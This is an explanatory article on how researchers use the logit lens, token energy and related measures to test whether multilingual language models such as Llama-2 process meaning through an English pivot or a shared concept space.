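# Measuring shared representations in multilingual models: logit lens, tuned lens, CKA and cross-lingual retrieval

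## What is claimed when a model is said to have a common code or a pivot language

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most such models learn from many languages at once and use a single set of parameters for all of them, so the same network can continue a French paragraph and translate German into Chinese. The languages' shares of the training text are very uneven. For Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, the training text was 89.7 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The Chinese share still amounted to 2.6 billion tokens out of two trillion.

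Two explanations of how multilingual models work are common. In one, a model holds meanings in a single internal form, a common code, that serves all its languages. In the other, it works in a pivot language, which is English or whatever language dominated its training, and translates at the end. An Estonian news report from 2023 said that the machine thinks in English and turns the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. The idea became a serious research question when *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) found that the middle layers of Llama-2 yield English words as the model goes from a French prompt to a Chinese answer. If English is a pivot, its vocabulary, grammar and metaphors could shape what a model writes in Estonian. Without a pivot, another explanation is needed for how models do so well in languages that make up little of their training data.

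Both explanations are claims about long lists of numbers inside the network, and testing them starts from how those numbers arise.

### From *fleur* to 花

In one prompt, Wendler and colleagues list the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain, each with its Chinese translation. They then give *fleur* ("flower") and stop just after the opening quotation mark of the missing Chinese word. The correct continuation is 花.

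A model first splits such a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. It splits words more finely in some languages than in others. Of the simple words in the experiment, 55 per cent of the French ones were single tokens, but only 13 per cent of the Russian ones were. For Chinese, the researchers kept only single-token words, so that the probability of the right answer is the probability of one token.

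For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state that it receives and does not replace it. Writing $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$ before a given layer and $h_i'$ for the one after it,

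$$h_i' = h_i + f(h_1, \dots, h_i).$$

The function $f$, which differs from layer to layer, has two parts. An attention step takes information only from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the state has the same number of coordinates at every depth.

In the *fleur* prompt, the model predicts the translation at the last position, the opening quotation mark. The initial vector there is the vector for a quotation mark and contains nothing about flowers or Chinese. Attention has to bring in the meaning from the position of *fleur* and the target language from the label and the worked examples. By the last layer, the sum of all these additions has to favour 花 over 31,999 other tokens.

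The model turns the last hidden state into a prediction in three steps. A final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token. Row times vector gives one number per token, its logit, and the number is high when the vector points the same way as the row. Last comes the softmax, which converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

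$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The exponential turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another token's gets about seven times the other token's probability.

In normal use, only the last layer's hidden states go through this read-out. Later layers use the earlier hidden states, which also contain much that is irrelevant to the next token, such as information that attention will need in later layers. Somewhere between the layer where the meaning of *fleur* reaches the quotation mark and the layer where 花 ranks first, that meaning exists as part of a vector, and the dispute is over what form it has there.

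### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

According to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025), a model could operate in a space centred on English or its main training language (a pivot language), in a space that belongs to no language (a common code), or in a space that depends on the language of the input (separate processing).

If there is a common code, the state that stands for the meaning of *fleur* should be much the same when the prompt contains German *Blume* in its place. "Much the same" has no natural threshold in a space of thousands of dimensions, so Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, replace it with a comparison. Let $M(w)$ be the model's representation of a text $w$, let $w'$ be its translation, and let $u$ be an unrelated text in the language of $w'$. The hypothesis then requires that

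$$\text{sim}(M(w), M(w')) > \text{sim}(M(w), M(u)).$$

This prediction is testable but not very demanding. Two states can satisfy it by sharing a little meaning, even if each still strongly reflects its own language. A stricter prediction is that the model can use one state in place of the other, so a researcher who copies the middle-layer state from the *Blume* run into the *fleur* run should still get 花. The hypothesis does not require the shared state to resemble a word of any language.

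"The same representation" is also ambiguous. French and Chinese sentences might lie in the same place in the space, or in different places but in the same arrangement, so that a rotation would map one set of points onto the other. Wu and colleagues mean the same place, where later layers can process both languages without conversion. Some measures do not distinguish between the two.

The pivot hypothesis is more specific. In Zhao and colleagues' version, as summarised in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a model converts its input into English for reasoning, brings in knowledge from its various languages, and then generates the answer in the target language. Translations should lie close together in the middle layers under this hypothesis too, since *fleur* and *Blume* would both have become "flower" by then, so their closeness cannot distinguish a pivot from a common code.

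A resemblance to English in particular would distinguish an English pivot from a common code. The middle states should look like the states the model produces for English text, and at the quotation mark, *flower* should be readable in earlier layers than 花. A literal pivot would also lose distinctions that English does not express. German has *kennen* for knowing a person and *wissen* for knowing a fact, and French divides *connaître* and *savoir* in much the same way, but English uses *know* for both. A model that translated German into French through English words would have to recover the difference from context. For a model trained mostly on Chinese text, the pivot hypothesis predicts the same effects with Chinese in place of English.

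The last possibility is that each language has its own machinery. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel inside the company's model, Claude. If so, the two languages would occupy separate regions of the space in the middle layers as well as at the two ends, a sentence would be no closer to its translation than to any other sentence, and copying a state across languages would produce nonsense. Complete separation is hard to reconcile with the training figures, because a 0.13 per cent share is very little data for a self-sufficient Chinese model. Partial separation is more plausible. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a model uses the same internal circuitry where English and Chinese share a grammatical process and different circuitry where their grammars differ.

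### Why mixtures are possible

The hypotheses do not exclude one another, because a vector can hold several things at once. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) splits the representations of multilingual BERT (mBERT), an earlier model for 104 languages, into a language-neutral part and a language-specific part. Schut and colleagues write the same idea as a sum. They propose that the state for "capital of Canada" is a part for Ottawa plus a part for English, and that the state for the Dutch *hoofdstad van Canada* is the same Ottawa part plus a part for Dutch.

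The mixture of these two claims that matters most for the tools comes from Wendler and colleagues, who propose that all languages share a space of concepts which happens to lie nearer to English words than to others. Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the space has two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The unembedding row for *flower* is (1, −1) and the row for 花 is (0.6, 1), so the English row has the stronger concept component. The example ignores the final normalisation. A middle-layer state of (4, 0) marks the concept but no language, and it could have come from a French, German or Russian prompt. Its logits are 4 for *flower* and 2.4 for 花, which makes the English token about five times as probable. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 2 and 4.4, and 花 becomes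 about eleven times as probable as *flower*. Decoding the two states would give "flower" and then 花, although no step translated anything into English.

Wu and colleagues say that a model's dominant language "anchors" the shared space, and they express this as a separate inequality from the one about translations. In an English-dominant model, the state for a Chinese text lies closer to the English token for its continuation than to the Chinese token. A model trained on a balanced mixture of languages might satisfy the inequality about translations but not this one.

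Whether an anchored common code counts as a pivot depends partly on how "pivot" is defined. Wendler and colleagues write that English could still be a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, use "pivot language" for a representation that all languages share, which other researchers would call a common code. This confusion also affects how researchers cite the Llama-2 study. Harrasse and colleagues cite it as work suggesting that models process other languages through English-biased representations. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites it as support for a language-agnostic view, and Schut and colleagues also read it that way. A reader who meets the phrase "thinks in English" should check which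 of the two inequalities the measurements behind it address.

Mixtures can also vary with depth. A model might represent languages separately in the first layers, where it assembles words from fragments, share representations between them in the middle layers, and separate them again near the output, where it must produce specific words. In that case, a claim about "the model" needs to specify which layers it covers. The mixture may also differ by type of word, since a noun like *fleur* has a close counterpart in most languages and a French article does not.

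### Parallel sentences and pooling

To compare languages, a researcher needs inputs that mean the same thing, such as parallel sentences, which are translations of one another. FLORES+ is a standard collection of parallel sentences in more than 200 languages, and its test portion has 1,012 segments. Segments with the same number correspond across all the languages, so segment 500 in Xhosa can be compared directly with segment 500 in Vietnamese, without going through English (Burchell, Maillard and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task*).

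*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset built to evaluate machine translation, and some of its features matter more when it is used to study a model's hidden states. The original sentences come from English news articles, children's non-fiction and travel guides. They were usually taken three to five in a row and average 21 words each. The 1,012 test segments come from only 281 articles, so most have two or three others on the same subject. A vector that captured little more than the topic would therefore narrow the search for a translation to a handful of candidates.

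Nearly all the other versions are translations from English. Goyal and colleagues accept the risk of "translationese", the stiff or over-literal style of translated text, because they expect it to matter little next to the severe mistakes that translation systems make in low-resource languages. The risk matters more when studying whether a model's representations lean towards English, because French that follows English phrasing may look closer to English than French written by a French journalist. A team that checked the Norwegian Bokmål version for anglicisms, word-by-word translation and grammatical errors had to revise two thirds of its sentences, according to Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*. Scores from before and after such a revision are not strictly comparable.

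Before computing any similarity score, researchers must also choose how to reduce each sentence's hidden states to one vector, a step called pooling. A sentence of 21 words has at least 21 hidden states at every layer, and its Chinese translation will usually have a different number, in a different order. The most common method is to average the hidden states of all the tokens. Another is to take the last token's state, as Wu and colleagues do after placing each sentence in a template. Because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last state is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence, while an average also includes early states that had access to only a word or two.

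In mBERT, where attention runs in both directions, some researchers used the state at a special marker that opens every input to represent the sentence. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, object that mBERT's training makes this marker summarise the sentence only at the last layer, so its state in the middle layers represents the sentence's meaning poorly. They attribute a contradiction between two published conclusions about mBERT to this choice combined with the choice of similarity index. The description of any result should therefore include the pooling method.

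### What each tool measures

The tools test different properties of these vectors. The logit lens and the tuned lens show which vocabulary token could be read out of a hidden state before the remaining layers have run. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether two sets of items, such as French segments and their Chinese counterparts, have the same pattern of similarities within each set. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) tests whether each item has the same closest neighbours in both sets. Translation retrieval tests whether the closest vector to an item in the other language is its translation.

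*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses "mutual nearest neighbors" to mean pairs of items from two different sets, where each item is among the other's closest. The mKNN score has a similar name but is a different calculation, which compares neighbour lists drawn up within each set.

The lenses are applied at a single position, such as the quotation mark after *fleur*, and measure how close the model's representation is to the words of a particular language. The other measures usually use pooled sentence representations and test how much the languages share. CKA and mKNN compare how sentences are arranged, so two languages in separate regions could still score well if their sentences had the same layout within each region. Retrieval compares the vectors of the two languages directly, so their positions must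 be comparable. A high CKA score and a lens reading of "flower" can come from the same layer of the same model and support different claims about it.

None of these measurements is an observation of an internal language. A speaker can say whether a written sentence is Dutch or German, and a programmer can score a language detector against such labels, but hidden states come with no labels. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, therefore treat the "latent language" of a hidden state as an unobserved variable, and each tool's output as an estimate that depends on the kind of evidence the tool extracts. They found that these estimates conflict on the same hidden states, and without a ground truth they could not say which, if any, was right.

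Researchers can settle part of the question in advance by controlling the training data. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on mixtures in which English made up between 90 and 20 per cent of the text, and one model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English left out. That last model had next to no English to pivot through, so a tool that indicated an English pivot in its middle layers would be wrong. The model could still pivot through French or have a common code, and its training mixture does not show which.

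## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

A model's hidden states have the same number of coordinates at every depth, so the read-out that normally follows the last layer also works on a state from any earlier one. Using it there is the logit lens. For a hidden state $h$,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h)),$$

where Norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at whatever layer and position the researcher chooses. The method needs no training, but it does need the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models. It goes back to a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a writer known as nostalgebraist. Four years later Wendler and colleagues used it to look for a pivot language.

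The lens gives sensible words only if the coordinates mean roughly the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is plausible because of the way each layer builds on the one before. Write $h^{(l)}$ for the state at one position after layer $l$, and $f_j$ for what layer $j$ adds to it. In a model with $L$ layers,

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + f_{l+1} + \dots + f_L.$$

If we ignore the normalisation, multiplying both sides by $W_U$ turns this into a sum of logits. The first term gives the lens reading at layer $l$, which is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing.

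Training directly constrains only the final sum, not the partial sums at intermediate layers. A network could store its intermediate results in rotated coordinates and rotate them back at the end, in which case the partial sums would decode to nonsense. There is little reason to expect this, since a layer that adds only a little leaves the coordinates as they were. In practice, the partial sums decode to sensible words in many models but not all. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families.

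Not all studies normalise the hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, for example, omits this step. Rescaling the hidden state multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which preserves their order but changes the probabilities. In the earlier invented example, logits of 4 for *flower* and 2.4 for 花 made the English token about five times as probable. If the state were half as long, the logits would be 2 and 1.2, and the ratio would fall to about two. The normalisation in Llama-2 also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the order as well. Probabilities from two studies are comparable only if both treated normalisation in the same way.

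### From tokens to languages

The lens returns tokens, and many tokens belong to more than one language, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing prompts with one obvious answer and tracking only that answer, in the output language and in English.

They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translations were also single tokens. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian with DeepL, supplying a sentence of context for each to disambiguate words with several meanings. They dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word. For example, they excluded *photographier* because a high probability for "photo" could indicate the start of either the French word or "photograph". For two of their three tasks, this left 139 Chinese,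 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

Many of these words consist of several tokens, and even *flower* can begin in more than one way. The researchers therefore added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the answer. If $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$,

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t).$$

For *flower*, the set Start contains "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word, each with and without a leading space. For 花, it contains the character's own token and the token for the first byte of its computer encoding. The English and Chinese scores do not add up to 1, because other tokens have the rest of the probability. Each score is an upper limit on the probability that the model is about to write this particular word, since thousands of words begin with "f" and many Chinese characters share a first byte.

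A lens reading depends as much on the token position as on the word. Wendler and colleagues read the state at the quotation mark that opens the missing answer. After *fleur*, the next token is a closing quotation mark, so a lens reading there would mostly concern punctuation, even though the word's meaning has to pass through that position.

### Three phases in Llama-2

The experiments covered Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and three tasks. The translation task used the *fleur* prompt with other words. When the output language was Chinese, there were 353 prompts, pooled from German, French and Russian. In the repetition task, the prompt contained four words, each written twice, followed by a fifth for the model to copy. In the cloze task, the prompt gave two solved examples, and the model then had to supply the missing first word of a new sentence, such as a description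 of the thing people use to play soccer and basketball.

When the answer was Chinese, the translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese answer rose slowly, overtook the English, and then increased steeply over the last five layers. These curves are averages over prompts, so a value of 0.5 could mean that the probability was 0.5 on every prompt, or that it was 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

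Wendler and colleagues also computed the entropy of the full distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. An even spread over all 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, and each bit less corresponds to half as many equally likely tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they distinguish three phases during translation into Chinese:

| Layers | Entropy | Leading language |
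|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

An entropy of fourteen bits corresponds to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, so the lens decoded almost nothing from the first half of the network. One or two bits correspond to an even choice among two to four tokens. In the second phase, English therefore led when nearly all the probability lay on a handful of tokens, so its lead was more than a slight edge in a nearly uniform distribution.

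In almost every combination of language and model size, noise came first, then English, then the output language. The same order appeared in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. The exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word, or earlier. The researchers suspect that tokenisation explains this, because a model might rely less on English when a word has its own token. All their Chinese answers were single tokens, compared with 43 per cent of the German ones.

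Their own test of Estonian does not fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of the smallest model. When the model translated into Estonian, English came first as usual. Copying a word may not require its meaning, but then it is unclear why German, French and Russian words went through an English phase when the model copied them.

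### Token energy

Because of a second measurement on the same states, Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and then out of it, even though English's thirty-layer lead suggests that it does.

The lens registers a hidden state only through its products with the rows of the unembedding matrix. Any part of the state at right angles to all the rows would leave every logit unchanged, although later layers could still use it. Token energy measures how much of a state lies in directions that do affect the logits. Let $v$ be the number of tokens and $\hat U$ the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1. Then

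$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat U h \rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat U \hat U^\top \rVert_F^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the rows. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The denominator is the average squared cosine among the rows, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A state has an energy of 1 when it is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is.

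A state can decode clearly and still have low energy. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the state might be (1, 0, 2). The lens ranks the first token above the second. The state's squared cosines with the two rows are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The average squared cosine between rows, counting each row with itself, is 0.5, so $E^2$ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Four fifths of the state's squared length lies in the third coordinate, which has no effect on either logit. Increasing that coordinate would lower the energy further without changing the order of the tokens.

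In the largest Llama-2, energy stayed near 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 per cent just as Chinese overtook English. The formula defines the square of the energy, so 20 per cent means that a state's average squared cosine with the vocabulary was about 4 per cent of a typical token's, and 30 per cent means about 9 per cent. Llama-2's unembedding rows span all 8,192 dimensions, so the lens can detect every direction to some extent. But half of the rows' variance is in a quarter of the principal directions, and a state can lie mostly in directions where the rows vary little.

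Energy remained low for as long as English was more probable than the target language. If the middle layers held an English word ready for output, their states should resemble last-layer states and have similarly high energy. Wendler and colleagues therefore prefer a concept space near English to a literal English pivot. They attribute its closeness to English to the mostly English training text, and think that the middle states also contain information about the context and the target language. On this account, energy rises in the last layers as they discard whatever is irrelevant to the next token.

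The measurement is good evidence that the middle states contain much more than an English word. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the state is neutral between languages, because low energy does not show what that part represents. That part could include English grammar or associations peculiar to English, neither of which has to point towards an output token. The researchers write that they have "limited understanding of the structure of this space".

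They also drew a map in which each state's path passes a cluster of English tokens before reaching a Chinese one. The map adds little independent support because its distances come from the lens probabilities.

### A decodable token may go unused

A lens reading gives the probability that the model's own read-out would assign to a token if applied at a given layer and position. It does not show whether the later layers use that token. Those layers receive the hidden state, not the list of tokens, and multiply it by their own weights, which can respond to quite different directions from those in the unembedding matrix.

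In the invented two-coordinate example, the middle state decoded to *flower*, but the later layer that produced 花 used no English-specific information. In another network, a later layer might detect the direction of the English word and look up its Chinese equivalent. The lens would give the same readings for both networks, first *flower* and then 花. To tell the networks apart, we have to change the state and observe the effect on the output, as in activation patching.

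A word's absence from the read-out is harder still to interpret. At the quotation mark, the first 40 layers of the largest Llama-2 decode to no particular word, but later layers depend on what these layers compute. The meaning of *fleur* may be present at that position in a form that the read-out does not register, or it may still be at the position of *fleur*, to be copied over by a later attention step. Even a clear English reading comes partly from the read-out itself, which favours some tokens over others.

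### Content words in open-ended text

Language models are not usually used for translation drills with one right answer. Schut and colleagues instead applied the logit lens while four models generated open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, continuing openings such as *Il a vu un* ("He saw a"). The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Google's Gemma-2-27B, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B and Cohere's Aya-23-35B, and each generated 720 sentences.

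Free text has no set answer to track from layer to layer, so the researchers started from the words the model wrote. For each word, they collected the English words that the lens had decoded from the hidden states and asked GPT-4o to pick the closest in meaning and grade it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They counted a word as having passed through English if the grade was 4 or 5. They checked 100 of the grades by hand.

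When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on calm water, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its hidden states before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English word appeared before *du* or *le*. More generally, nouns and verbs often had an English counterpart in the hidden states, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles seldom did. In Mandarin, the share of words with an English counterpart was 71 per cent for Gemma, 69 for Mixtral, 55 for Llama and 41 for Aya.

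The two ends of that ranking match the models' training, since Schut and colleagues list Gemma as an English-only model and Aya as a model for 23 languages. The gap between Mixtral and Llama is harder to explain because it also appears in French and German, which both models support. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have less room for separate representations.

These percentages are not comparable with Wendler and colleagues' probabilities, because the percentages count words that had an English match anywhere among the decoded tokens, however briefly. GPT-4o chose the best candidate from a list, and close synonyms counted, so some matches will be accidental. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch *water*, cannot be assigned to either, and the researchers marked their share separately. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference between content words and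 grammatical words, because some grammatical words, such as French *du* ("of the"), have no exact one-word English translation.

A token decoded with the logit lens does not always correspond to the next word the model writes. In one of their Dutch examples, "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before Llama wrote *kweken*, the Dutch verb for growing things.

Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in a space centred on English, and they present this as a disagreement with Wendler and colleagues. The lens results do little to distinguish the two positions, because a shared space that lies nearest to English would also produce English nouns and verbs. Schut and colleagues base their case against a shared space more on experiments in which they steered the models' output with vectors derived from different languages.

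### Models with less English in their training

If English is the nearest language in Llama-2 because of the model's training mixture, a model trained on a different mixture should have a different nearest language. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* on eight models, two each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one model was an English-centred model trained further, mostly or wholly in the new language, and the other was trained on a mixture of languages from the start. The Japanese pair was Swallow, built on Llama-2, and LLM-jp-3, whose training text was 45.8 per cent English and 48.6 per cent Japanese.

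Single-token answers were not practical here. Many characters are common to Japanese and Chinese, and one character on its own often has no definite meaning, as Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, explained. The team chose 166 words that Japanese and Chinese write differently, and scored each as a whole. For a word with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they took the lens probability of $x_1$ at a given layer, appended $x_1$ to the prompt, took the probability of $x_2$ at the same layer, and so on. The score is the product

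$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

This is stricter than summing over first tokens, but it penalises words with more tokens. A one-token word with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8, and a three-token word with 0.8 at every step scores 0.51. Part of any gap between two languages may therefore reflect how finely the tokeniser splits their words.

On cloze questions in the language of each pair, Llama-2 again went through English. The adapted models showed a mixture in which English mostly remained stronger, whereas the models with mixed training from the start used mainly their own language and little English. The persistence of English in Swallow is less surprising given how little of its training text was Japanese. By the figures in the 2024 paper, Swallow received 100 billion further tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese, on top of Llama-2's two trillion, so Japanese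 makes up only roughly 4 per cent of the total.

The French and Arabic results are less certain. Lucie, the French model with mixed training, sometimes gave English words the higher probability. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to English answers that are also French words. For Arabic, they relied on GPT-4 translations that they could not fully check.

The most striking readings came from translation between two languages that a model doesn't specialise in. When the models were asked to translate French *préparation* into Chinese (准备), Llama-2's intermediate layers produced the English fragment "prepar", LLM-jp-3's produced the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's produced both. Across many language pairs, the source language had more influence on the earlier of these layers and the target language on the later ones. For example, Japanese became more probable in the earlier layers when the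 source language was close to Japanese, and in the later layers when the target language was. The *préparation* example is slightly ambiguous because 準備 is also how the word is written in traditional Chinese characters, but Japanese is the likelier reading for a model trained on so much Japanese.

Results like these rule out the possibility that the lens turns everything into English. They do not show whether the model uses a pivot language or a common code, since it could pivot through Japanese or represent concepts in a common code that lies near Japanese words.

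The team compared the content of the models' intermediate answers as well as their language. They asked 49 questions about "our country" in each language and tracked two answers through the layers, one correct for the United States and the other for a country where the question's language is spoken. When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers. Its final answer to the question about the official language was "English". The Japanese-trained models favoured the Japanese answer from an earlier layer.

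In *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 in which month the Japanese school year begins. Its middle layers decoded to "September", the American answer, then to "April" and briefly to "nine", before the model correctly gave the fourth month. The American answer could come from the facts that dominate English text, though, even if the model does not work in English.

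*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2. It tracks answers in 13 languages at once, adding up the probabilities of synonyms and ignoring probabilities below 0.1. During translation from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in Aya between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 showed mainly English until the end, and the Chinese adaptation showed mainly Chinese.

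Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's readings differed significantly from Llama's for more than half of the 13 languages. In all three models, the output language affected the readings more than the input language did. English was still the strongest language in Aya, despite the model's balanced training. The English-to-Chinese example cannot explain why, because English was also the source language, so an English word in the middle layers may be the word from the prompt.

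### Qwen and reasoning models

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, while the models answered exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. At each layer, they took the most probable token for every position of the output, joined the tokens into words and ran a language identifier over them, so their score does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

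In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3, English led until about layer 55, and the language of the question rose only after that. In the 8-billion-parameter version, English dominated most layers. BLOOM gave English a probability below 0.1 at every layer.

The Qwen results appear to extend and even strengthen the Llama-2 pattern, since English led from the early layers, where Wendler and colleagues had found no language. The scoring could explain that difference, because the identifier assigns a language to any string of letters, including the top token of a nearly even distribution, so meaningless early readings can count as English. The BLOOM result needs more caution, because the lens is known to give implausible predictions for that model. The lack of English words may mean only that the lens does not suit BLOOM's middle layers.

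The question arises again with reasoning models because they write out their working before they answer, which makes its language visible. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that these models' internal predictions develop in much the same way across prompt languages, broadly following the pattern for English.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, compared three related models at the first token of their reasoning: Qwen-3-8B; Swallow, a version of it with further Japanese training; and CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai trained from Swallow to reason only in Japanese. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, Jinnai could measure only English against everything else. Jinnai calls the lens evidence "suggestive rather than causal". On science questions in English, Qwen-3-8B shifted to English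 at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves through most of the network, so their middle layers did not show which model would reason in English. The curves separated only in the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

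## Why the logit lens favours some tokens and languages

All these studies turned middle-layer states into words with an unembedding matrix that was fitted only to last-layer states during training. When applied to other states, the matrix is biased towards some tokens. If it is biased towards English tokens, a language-neutral state can still decode to an English word. These biases have several causes, not all of which favour English.

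### Average bias

The simplest sign of a preference is a token that gets too much or too little probability on average, whatever the text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures this by running a model over a large sample of text and averaging its predictions across all positions. Let $p(t)$ be the average probability of token $t$ at the final layer, and $q_l(t)$ its average probability under the lens at layer $l$. The average bias of the lens at that layer is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

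$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t)}{q_l(t)}.$$

The lens's bias is zero when the lens and the final layer give every token the same average probability. Suppose that, averaged over a mixed text, the final layer splits its probability evenly between English and Chinese, while the lens gives English 90 per cent. If we treat each language as a single token, the bias is 0.74 bits.

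In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the logit lens typically gave the tokens that the model predicts between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their proper probability. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which are from the same family but differ 75-fold in size, diverge by only 0.0068 bits. GPT-Neo is one of the models on which the logit lens works badly, so these figures shouldn't be used to estimate the bias in Llama-2.

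The lens is biased because it leaves out what the later layers would have added. Let $m_l$ be the average of these contributions, $f_{l+1} + \dots + f_L$, over many texts. If we ignore the normalisation, every reading at layer $l$ lacks the logits $W_U m_l$, which are the same for every prompt. Since $m_l$ can be far from zero, the omission can shift all readings in the same direction as well as making individual ones less accurate. The lens therefore gives too low a logit to any token whose row of $W_U$ points along $m_l$. Adding a constant vector to the state before the read-out can correct this part of the error, and the tuned lens extends the same idea.

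The lens's predictable bias also means that we should not read a curve across layers as a record of the model revising its estimate as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster who could foresee the next revision would make it at once, so the direction of each revision should be unpredictable. But anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which way its readings will move.

By this definition, the English phase in Llama-2 is itself a bias, because when the model translates into Chinese, its middle layers predictably give English words more probability than the final layer does. This would count as bias even if the model really worked in English. A pivot through English would not raise the measure on English text, where the pivot word and the answer would be the same, but on Chinese text the measure would combine any pivot with the read-out's own skew towards certain tokens.

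In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens often made the cruder error of ranking the input token at that position first. This could partly explain why Tamo and colleagues found so little English in BLOOM. They decoded every position of the model's answers, where this error would return the answer's own Spanish or Hindi tokens.

### Row length

A logit is a dot product, so it depends on the length of a token's row as well as its direction. If $w_t$ is the row for token $t$,

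$$z_t = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w_t \rVert \cos(h, w_t).$$

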